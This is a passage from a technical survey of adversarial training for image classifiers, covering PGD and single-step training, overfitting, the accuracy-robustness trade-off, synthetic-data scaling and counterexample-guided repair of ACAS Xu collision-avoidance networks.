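They tried three rules. The first, standard robustness, limits how much the network's outputs may change when the image changes by up to ε. The second, Lipschitz robustness, is stricter and limits the change in the outputs in proportion to the change in the image. The third requires the score of the correct class to stay above 0.52.

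On the small networks, both kinds of augmentation left the network less robust than ordinary training did. Adversarial training gave the best protection against attacks on the first and third rules, and training on the Lipschitz rule came next. Attacks on the Lipschitz rule defeated every network except the clothing network trained on that rule, which showed some resistance.

Accuracy on clean images gave no sign of the harm from augmentation:

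| Training | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Augmentation, random | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation, one-step | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| Constraint, standard robustness | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| Constraint, Lipschitz | 86.6% | 93.1% |
| Constraint, correct-class score | 88.1% | 91.9% |

The networks trained on one-step examples had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets. Adversarial training had the lowest, and on traffic signs it reduced clean accuracy by almost nine points. The Lipschitz constraint looks like a better compromise there, with the second-best robustness and slightly higher clean accuracy than ordinary training.

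Casadio and colleagues also used the verifier Marabou on smaller networks, with 30 hidden units instead of 100. Marabou proved that the label never changed within ε for 34.0% of clothing images after training on the Lipschitz rule, compared with 1.5% after ordinary training. For traffic signs, the figures were 4.5% and 0.5%. They did not run the verifier on networks trained with augmentation or adversarial training, so the ranking of those methods is based only on attacks.

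Part of the problem with augmentation was the size of the networks. When Casadio and colleagues repeated the comparison on images of clothing with an 18-layer convolutional network, augmentation did improve robustness over ordinary training, but by less than every other method they tried.

This is only indirect evidence about stored and fresh examples, because Casadio and colleagues do not state whether they made the added images once or kept making new ones during training. They describe adding two images per original to the dataset, which suggests a fixed set. The distinction hardly matters for the random images, which cannot go out of date because random sampling does not depend on the network. Those images gave a poor result because they were made without a search.

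Training on the one-step images used a weaker attack than adversarial training and kept the clean images in the training set, and its examples may also have been old. The comparison therefore shows that adding a few easily made variants of each image is much less effective than training on the output of a PGD search, but not how much of the gap comes from storing the examples. The census experiment by Rivas and Frank is more direct evidence on that point.

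### The cost of searching at every update

Shafahi and colleagues point out that training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, because each attack step computes a gradient for the pixels, which takes about as much work as one for the weights.

With 50,000 images and 100 epochs, ordinary training takes 50,000 × 100 = 5 million computations, counting one gradient for one image as one computation. Adversarial training with 10 attack steps takes 11 times as many, or 55 million. If an engineer instead attacks each image once after ordinary training, also with 10 steps, the attacks take 50,000 × 10 = 500,000 computations. Fine-tuning for five epochs on the original and attacked images takes another 100,000 × 5 = 500,000. Together, the attacks and fine-tuning add 1 million computations to the original 5 million.

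Repeated rounds reduce this advantage because the stored set grows. If every round attacks all 50,000 originals, adds the results to the store and fine-tunes for five epochs on everything collected so far, ten rounds add about 21 million computations. The total passes the 55 million needed for full adversarial training by the seventeenth round.

Real training times are close to these estimates. Shafahi and colleagues took 780 minutes to train an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes to train one with seven-step PGD. The second took 6.9 times as long as the first, compared with the factor of 8 predicted by the formula.

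### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues removed most of the extra cost by getting two uses from each gradient computation. When a program computes how the loss depends on the weights, it can find out how the loss depends on the pixels in the same pass through the network. Their method, called free adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ.
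2. Compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels in a single pass.
3. Update the weights with the first gradient and δ with the second, keeping δ within ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch until it has had m updates, then move to the next batch and keep δ as the starting point.

They divided the number of epochs by m so that training required the same amount of computation as ordinary training. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes. The network's accuracy was 86.0% on clean images and 46.3% under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% for the network trained with seven-step PGD. With m = 2, robust accuracy was 33.4% because the attack had too few steps on each batch.

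This method computes the pixel gradient from the weights before the latest update, so every perturbation is one update behind. The results suggest that this short delay does little harm.

δ also carries over from one batch to the next, which is stranger because the new batch contains different images. *SORA* (2026) connects this choice to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many different images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, doubted that an old perturbation would be a good starting point for new images. They suspected that the benefit came just from starting somewhere other than zero.

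### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

To test this idea, Wong and colleagues went back to the one-step attack of 2014 and began each attack at a random point in the perturbation set. An update then needs two gradient computations, one for the pixels and one for the weights. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

| Attack during training | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
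|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step from the previous perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| One step from a random point | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step from a random point | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step from a random point | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

A random starting point worked slightly better than the previous perturbation, which supports their suspicion. In this table, single-step training is 4.6 points worse than PGD training with the same efficient techniques, although they describe it as equally effective. Single-step training took 12 minutes and PGD training took 69.

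The paper's short training time also comes more from those techniques than from the simpler attack. With lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes. An older PGD setup with a different network had taken more than 80 hours. Using single-step attacks instead of PGD reduced the time from 17.5 minutes to 6.3.

Wong and colleagues used an exact verifier to check that the robustness on digits was real. They trained small networks with ε = 0.3 but tested them at ε = 0.1, because verification at ε = 0.3 took too long. The verifier proved the single-step network robust on 96.8% of the test images and the PGD network robust on 96.7%.

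The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD drops suddenly to 0%, even on the training images, while the network still does well against the one-step attack. The failure can't be detected from clean accuracy, which stays at about 85%. Wong and colleagues suggest that the cause is a lack of variety in the examples. An attack that starts from the original image and takes a full step changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network is never trained on the smaller changes that PGD can use.

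Running PGD on a small batch of training images at intervals, and stopping the training when accuracy falls, saves some of the robustness that the collapse would otherwise destroy. In the two failed cases, this gave robust accuracies of 38.9% and 40.4%, but clean accuracy was only about 71% because the networks had not finished training. Newer methods still try to avoid the collapse, and *SORA* includes plain single-step training as a baseline for judging how well they do so.

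These experiments separate the effect of a search's strength from the effect of its timing. A weak search can be enough if it runs at every update and produces varied examples. But developers still have to keep testing the network with a stronger attack, because a network that has lost its robustness still looks robust under the weak one.

### Starting from a trained network

Jeddi and colleagues instead reduced computation by shortening the training. They noticed that when a network trains against PGD from scratch, its robustness on test images peaks early and later declines. So they started with a network already trained on ordinary images and trained it briefly against PGD, using a learning-rate schedule they call "slow start, fast decay". They report better clean and robust accuracy than the leading adversarial training methods of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with about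 a tenth to an eighth of the computation.

This changes the comparison with stored examples, since both methods can now start from the same trained network. With the earlier figures of 50,000 images and 10 attack steps, the extra costs for five epochs are:

| Added to a trained network | Calculation | Computations |
|---|---|---|
| One stored attack per image, then fine-tuning on the doubled set | 50,000 × 10 + 100,000 × 5 | 1 million |
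| New 10-step PGD at every update | 50,000 × 5 × 11 | 2.75 million |
| New single-step attack at every update | 50,000 × 5 × 2 | 0.5 million |

Fresh PGD examples now take less than three times as much computation as stored ones, whereas full adversarial training from scratch took 55 million. Fresh single-step examples take half as much as the stored set, but training on them risks collapse. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to prefer stored examples for image classifiers with a simple limit on each pixel. It is a better reason when each search for an example is slow, as it was for DeepFool, or when people must do the searching.

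The saving is most useful for networks that few groups could afford to retrain. Jeddi and colleagues give the example of classifiers trained on billions of loosely labelled images. Their largest test used ImageNet, which has over a million images, so their results do not establish how well brief adversarial training works on the much larger vision models that people now fine-tune. Researchers are still studying the balance between accuracy and robustness in fine-tuning, as in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025).

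### When fresh examples undo earlier fixes

Always using the newest examples can also fail. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *SoundnessBench* while building test cases for verifiers. They wanted networks with a known counterexample that attacks could not find, so that any verifier claiming to prove robustness there must contain a bug. Each network therefore had to misclassify one planted point in an image's perturbation set and withstand PGD everywhere else.

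Training with new PGD examples alone had difficulty converging. Zhou and colleagues report that training on a new perturbation often made the network fail on others, including those from previous epochs. To prevent this, they kept each image's perturbations from the last w epochs and trained on all of them, while continuing to search for new ones. With w = 1, the method is ordinary adversarial training.

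They tested four values of w on small convolutional networks, using random inputs of 25 or 75 numbers. Each network had ten planted counterexamples. One counted as a success if the network misclassified it and much stronger attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, found no counterexample around that image. The table gives the average number of successes over five runs:

| ε | Input size | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 | w = 300 |
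|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Ten epochs of training on stored perturbations made no difference, and at least a hundred epochs were needed for any success in this test. Training on 300 stored perturbations takes only 300 gradient computations, whereas finding a single new one could take up to 22,500 (150 restarts of 150 steps).

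The conflict in these networks is artificial, since ordinary adversarial training does not also train the network to give a wrong answer inside the perturbation set. There was also very little data, and the labels were random. Mądry and colleagues discarded every adversarial example after one update and still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily on real images. Keeping old examples is therefore most likely to help when fixing errors in one part of the perturbation set tends to cause errors in another. In that case, they work best alongside a continuing search, which is still needed to find the failures created by the latest update.

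## What adversarial training costs in accuracy, data and overfitting

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On the traffic signs that Casadio and colleagues used, accuracy fell by almost nine percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether robustness makes this loss unavoidable or whether small datasets and imperfect training methods cause it. If the loss is unavoidable, making a network robust by fine-tuning on counterexamples will lower accuracy too.

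### A problem where no classifier is both accurate and robust

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple problem in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one fairly reliable feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn at random with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

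With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore does best by relying on the weak features. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the same classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

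The two sources of information cannot be combined safely, because attacked weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. Suppose the reliable feature is +1 and the weak features point to −1. On clean data, this means that the reliable feature is wrong. Under attack, it usually means that the weak features are wrong, and the classifier cannot tell which situation it is in. If it sides with the reliable feature in a share q of these conflicts, then, ignoring the rare clean inputs whose weak features mislead,

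clean accuracy = 1 − 0.05q and robust accuracy = 0.95q

| Conflicts decided by the reliable feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 76% |
| All | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do better. If the clean error rate is e, and the attacker can move each feature by at least 2η, robust accuracy is at most

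e · p / (1 − p)

which is 19e for p = 0.95. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 96% costs 19 points of robust accuracy. The proof covers every classifier, whatever the training method and however much data it uses. A network fine-tuned on stored counterexamples from this problem would face the same limit, and its loss of clean accuracy would appear as drawdown.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 look similar. With ε = 8/255, they compared ordinary training, adversarial training and a mixture in which half of each batch was clean:

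| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Half clean, half attacked | 84.7% | 37.6% |
| All attacked | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Adding clean images back to the training data raised clean accuracy by about five points and lowered robust accuracy by more than four. Engineers who mix original data into a set of counterexamples to limit drawdown may be making the same tradeoff.

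### How much more data robustness needs

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it may take more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes whose inputs are lists of d numbers. One class is centred on a point θ* and the other on −θ*. Each coordinate of θ* has a typical size of 1, and each input is its class's centre plus random noise with a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4) per coordinate.

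One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights. For 99% robust accuracy, averaging n such examples works if n is at least about

ε²√d

up to a constant factor, for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing.

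An example with d = 10,000, a centre whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 shows where the extra requirement comes from. A classifier learned from one example gives new inputs an average score of about 10,000 in favour of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it almost never makes a mistake on clean inputs. But its weights include the noise from that example, which makes many of them larger than necessary, and larger weights let an attacker change the score more. An attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong about half the time. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, so the attacker can lower the score by only about 5,400, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

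Four examples are few, but the number needed for robustness grows with the size of the input. If the input has 100 times as many numbers, robustness requires about ten times as many examples, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound also applies to stored counterexamples, because the proof uses a single fixed perturbation for each class and so doesn't require an attacker who adapts to the classifier. Attacked copies of the training examples do not help the learner, since they contain no information beyond the originals. New failures that people find and label, however, are extra data.

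How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In another of Schmidt and colleagues' models, every feature of a clean input is +1 or −1. A classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each feature to the nearer value, so one training example is again enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why robustness is much easier to achieve on them than on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%.

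### TRADES: choosing how much accuracy to give up

Engineers can adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy directly, usually with TRADES, a loss introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). TRADES divides the error under attack into natural error, on inputs the network misclassifies even without an attack, and boundary error, on inputs it classifies correctly until an attack pushes them across a decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of clean images and 54.2% of attacked ones, so its boundary error was 41.5%.

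The loss has an accuracy term and a stability term:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max { D(f_θ(x), f_θ(x′)) : x′ in S(x) }

D measures how much the predicted probabilities change between x and x′, and β sets the weight of D in the loss. Suppose there are two classes, and network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on its worst attacked version, while network B gives it 0.8 on both. With the usual choice of D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, A's loss is 0.105 + 0.226β and B's is 0.223. At β = 0.5, A has the slightly lower loss. At β = 5, A's loss is 1.24, so training favours B, which is less confident on the clean image but whose probabilities do not change under attack.

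The stability term does not contain the correct label y, so it can use unlabelled images, but it still requires a search for x′. An engineer could compute it on stored counterexamples instead of searching, but it would then encourage stability only at those points.

### Whether the loss of accuracy is inherent

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images do not force this trade-off. They measured the distances between images in standard datasets and found the classes well separated. If two images with different labels always differ by more than 2ε in some pixel, their perturbation sets do not overlap. A classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest image in the dataset would then label all the attacked images correctly. Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on training methods, which either let the output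 change too quickly around each image or generalise poorly. Adding dropout to robust training improved generalisation.

Their measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a finite sample can be well separated even if the trade-off is unavoidable on new inputs. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' model would also be well separated. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, and separation requires a difference of only 2ε, or 0.12.

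Raghunathan, Xie and Yang (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, show that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when there is no inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They construct a problem in which the best predictor is both accurate and robust, and the loss function is convex, so training can easily find its minimum. Adversarial training still gives worse clean accuracy than ordinary training when data are limited, but the gap shrinks as the number of examples grows. They also note that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reaches 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training images, so the networks are large enough to achieve both, and the difficulty is in generalising to new images.

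Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does, and uses unlabelled images for the stability part. It proves that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can need almost as few labels as ordinary learning. This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result, since the total number of examples is still large.

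*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) analyses a related method called robust self-training. An ordinary model labels the extra data, and a new model then trains robustly on all the data. This keeps the new model's predictions on ordinary inputs close to those of the ordinary model. The paper proves that the method removes the trade-off in linear regression. In experiments with more complex models, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over robust training on the labelled data alone.

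More data may not help at first. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that in some simple problems the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary models first grows with more data and later shrinks. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the early part of this pattern. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy with small training sets, especially on digits, but reduced it with larger ones. They took this as a sign of an inherent conflict between robustness and accuracy, but Chen and colleagues' result means that a widening gap could still close with enough data.

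So the theory allows both outcomes, and finding out which one applies to photographs takes experiments. The best evidence comes from training on far more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

### Robust overfitting

Training for longer rarely does much harm in ordinary deep learning, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) shows that it can make adversarially trained networks less robust on test images. This late decline, which led Jeddi and colleagues to shorten their training, happens while robustness on the training images is still rising. Engineers can limit the damage with early stopping, which means regularly attacking the network on held-out images and keeping the version that does best. For a CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original PGD training was as good as the leading methods of the time, so much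 of the apparent progress since 2017 had been no greater than the gain from early stopping.

Single-step training has a separate problem, catastrophic overfitting, which depends heavily on ε. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested models trained with a single-step attack against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is stronger than PGD alone. Robust accuracy was 61.6% at ε = 4/255 and 0.0% at 8/255.

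Robust overfitting occurs because adversarial training reuses the same images in every epoch, even though it searches for new perturbations at every update. A stored set of counterexamples repeats the perturbations too, so fine-tuning on it may overfit just as easily, but these experiments did not test that. Early stopping works for either method if the check on held-out images uses a new search for perturbations.

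With very little training data, adversarial training can produce a less robust model than ordinary training does. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports this for sets of 20 or 50 bird photographs under motion blur and changes in lighting. With more photographs, adversarial training helped. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses that the amount of training data matters.

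### Synthetic images and scaling laws

The largest gains since then have come from synthetic images. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, can produce millions of new examples for each class. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) found that training on these images largely removes robust overfitting. The network performed best before epoch 90 of 400 without generated images, and at the end of training with 20 million of them.

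Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, list results for CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of synthetic images. All of these networks are WideResNets, a common design whose name includes its depth and width:

| Synthetic images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
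| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, which means much of the accuracy lost in earlier networks was avoidable. The rows differ in more than the number of images, since the run with 20 million images also lasted six times as long as the run with 1 million, and the last network is much larger. The diffusion models had learned only from CIFAR-10, so the synthetic images added no new photographs. By Schmidt and colleagues' reasoning they added no information either, which suggests that earlier training had made poor use of the original images.

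Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For perfect synthetic images, one of their formulas for the loss is

A / N^a + B / D^b + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network reduces the A term and more images reduce the B term, but nothing reduces E.

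According to the formulas, the previous best network had been too large for its dataset. A network of 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network of 267 million weights. A larger run, on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Training at this scale takes more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

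Bartoldson and colleagues extend the curves much further and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs of the time. This long extrapolation is uncertain, and it assumes the training methods and network design of 2024. It also assumes a PGD search at every update, so it does not predict the results of fine-tuning on a stored set.

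Part of the remaining error comes from invalid test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best network misclassified, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some looked like a different class. If people would correctly label every image that the network got right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small, but it suggests that a limit of 8/255 allows changes that alter the correct label. The oversized changes in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' stored sets may have caused the same problem.

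### The best results in 2026

The top scores for robust image classifiers have risen slowly since 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the main public ranking for these classifiers. The highest CIFAR-10 score is 75.28%, from MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies the internal features of an adversarially trained network after training. MeanSparse also has the highest ImageNet score, 62.12%, at a smaller ε of 4/255.

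Newer work has mostly reduced the computation or improved clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues use a diffusion model's synthetic images and also train the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features, which raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to each image and then smooths it with an edge-preserving filter, both during adversarial training and afterwards. This used about 35% of the computation of Bartoldson and colleagues' best run.

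| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Huang and colleagues | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Stalder and colleagues | 90.12% | 74.32% |
| ImageNet | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet | Huang and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B | 76.30% | 56.42% |

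Stalder and colleagues' figure of 74.32% overstates their network's robustness, because random noise makes gradients less useful to an attacker. When AutoAttack averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to 73.00%, slightly below Bartoldson and colleagues' result. The saving in computation is therefore the more convincing gain.

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, but by less than it used to. The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, which is 5.9 and 12.2 points above the MeanSparse networks. Some of this difference comes from the network designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks only with ordinary networks of the same design, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older and weaker robust networks, and the ordinary accuracies come from published work with different training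 recipes, so the averages only roughly measure the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

Very large and varied datasets may further reduce the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares image networks that supply visual input to language models. One of them, adversarially trained at large scale on images paired with text, performed almost as well on clean inputs as CLIP, a standard image network that was not adversarially trained. It also had a better overall balance of clean performance and robustness than larger networks adversarially trained on images alone.

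### Protection against other kinds of change

Most of these results limit the change to each colour value separately, which researchers call an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ₂ limit restricts the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids. For example, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, for a total length of about 1.74. An ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 forbids that, but it allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

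Training a network against one kind of attack protects it only partly against the other. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, trained with the ℓ∞ limit, scored 73.68% against ℓ₂ attacks of size 0.5, while the best network in Bunzel's ℓ₂ ranking scored 87.28%. An ordinary network has almost no protection and scored 1.3% in Stalder and colleagues' test at nearly the same limit.

Improving robustness to the attack used in training does not always improve robustness to other attacks. In Huang and colleagues' list, using 50 million synthetic images instead of 20 million, along with a larger network, raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 67.31% to 70.69%, while accuracy under ℓ₂ attacks fell from 70.25% to 69.78%. Stalder and colleagues note that adversarial training can even make a network more vulnerable to some attacks it did not train on, so a new type of attack may require retraining,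 which takes a lot of computation.

Stored counterexamples have the same limitation, because they contain only the kinds of change that the search allowed. After fine-tuning on a new kind of change, engineers need to repeat the old attacks, since the update may have weakened protection against them.

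## Aircraft collision avoidance: repairing a network until a verifier finds no fault

A verifier can prove that a network has no counterexamples, but usually only if the network is much smaller than a modern image classifier. The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are small enough. Engineers can therefore find a counterexample, fine-tune the network on it, and repeat until a verifier proves that none is left.

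### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, may come too close. The original design looks up this advice in tables of several gigabytes. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers proposed neural networks to compress the tables. The neural version has 45 networks and picks one based on its previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights.

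The five inputs are the distance ρ and direction θ to the intruder, its heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft, v_own and v_int. The network scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (y₁), weak left (y₂), weak right (y₃), strong left (y₄) and strong right (y₅). The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for these networks. The second says that if the intruder is far away and much slower, clear of conflict must not be the worst-rated advice. With distances in feet and speeds in feet per second, this means:

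if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then y₁ ≤ max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅)

Of the 45 networks, 34 violate this property. To measure by how much, engineers use a satisfaction function, which is negative exactly when the network breaks the rule:

f = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁

If the scores are 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1, then f = 4 − 5 = −1. Clear of conflict has the worst score, and the network's advisory is a strong right turn, although the intruder is about 17 kilometres away.

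A property like this defines the acceptable outputs for every input in the region, so engineers do not need labelled examples there. The region has only five dimensions, so a verifier can cut it into boxes, calculate bounds on the scores in each box, and cut again where the bounds are too loose. Halving the range of every input gives 32 boxes, compared with about 10^236 for a 784-pixel image of a digit. Even so, the first attempts to verify the ten properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The networks remain a standard test for verifiers, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 combinations of a network and a property.

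### The repair loop

Counterexample-guided repair applies the cutting-set method to a network's weights. Each counterexample the verifier finds adds a constraint that f must be at least zero at that counterexample. Retraining must then satisfy every stored constraint while keeping the ordinary loss low. The loop ends when the verifier proves the property.

Boetius and colleagues list several methods that alternate between finding violations and removing them. The earliest is by Pulina and Tacchella (2010), who added counterexamples to the training set. Later methods treated the counterexamples as constraints. Goldberger and colleagues (2020) were the first to use a similar repair loop. They used a verifier to calculate the new weights directly, but searching for the smallest change that would repair the network was extremely slow.

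*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called nRepair. When the verifier cannot prove the property, nRepair halves the input region and tries each half separately. In the small regions that still fail, it adjusts the neurons that contribute most to a counterexample. This produces a collection of modified networks, with a gate that sends each input to the right one.

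### SpecRepair

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, kept a single network and trained it by gradient descent. Their search for counterexamples uses a global optimiser to make f as low as possible. They run the verifier only when this faster search finds nothing. Retraining then minimises

ordinary loss + the sum over stored points of μᵢ · max(0, −fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the value of f at stored point i. A point adds nothing to the loss once the network satisfies the property there. Each penalty weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles whenever a round of training fails to correct its point. A remaining violation of 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 to the loss at first and 0.8 after three doublings.

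The original ACAS Xu training data are not public, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues sampled random inputs and used the original network's outputs as targets. Accuracy here means how often the repaired network gives the same advice as the original. They compared four methods on 36 repair tasks, with a limit of three hours per task:

| Method | Successful repairs | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
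| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | Under 10 minutes |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 seconds |
| DL2, training with logical rules | 3 | 93.4% | 3 hours, over five settings |
| Goldberger and colleagues' method | 0 | – | Reached the limit |

SpecRepair made almost as many repairs as nRepair and changed the advice much less. Dong and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for nRepair on ACAS Xu, 98.46%, but on different tasks. The comparison is narrow because 33 of the 36 tasks concerned the second property. No method solved any of the other three, which covered the seventh property, the eighth, and a combination of five properties.

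After SpecRepair fixed one network, the verifier proved that the network satisfied the second property, but the repaired network gave the original advice on only 14.5% of the test inputs. Boetius and colleagues later repaired the same network using counterexamples from the verifier instead of the global optimiser, and it then gave the original advice on 99.5%. The two repairs changed the scores by similar amounts on average, 0.17 and 0.16, so the original network's lowest scores were probably close enough together that a small change could alter its advice.

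### Does the loop always end?

If the loop ends, the verifier has proved the property. Whether it must end depends on the model, the input region and the verifier.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the repair loop ends for models whose output is linear in the input, provided the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. The worst violation of a linear rule over a box of inputs is always at a corner, and a five-dimensional box has 32 corners. Once the loop has stored a corner, every later model satisfies the rule there, so the same corner cannot come up again and the loop must end after at most 32 repairs. The argument also works for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its output never switches between rising and falling as one input increases and the others stay fixed, so at least one corner is always among the worst points.

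The loop can run forever if the input region is unbounded. In one of Boetius and colleagues' examples, a model with a single weight θ must satisfy

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every number x

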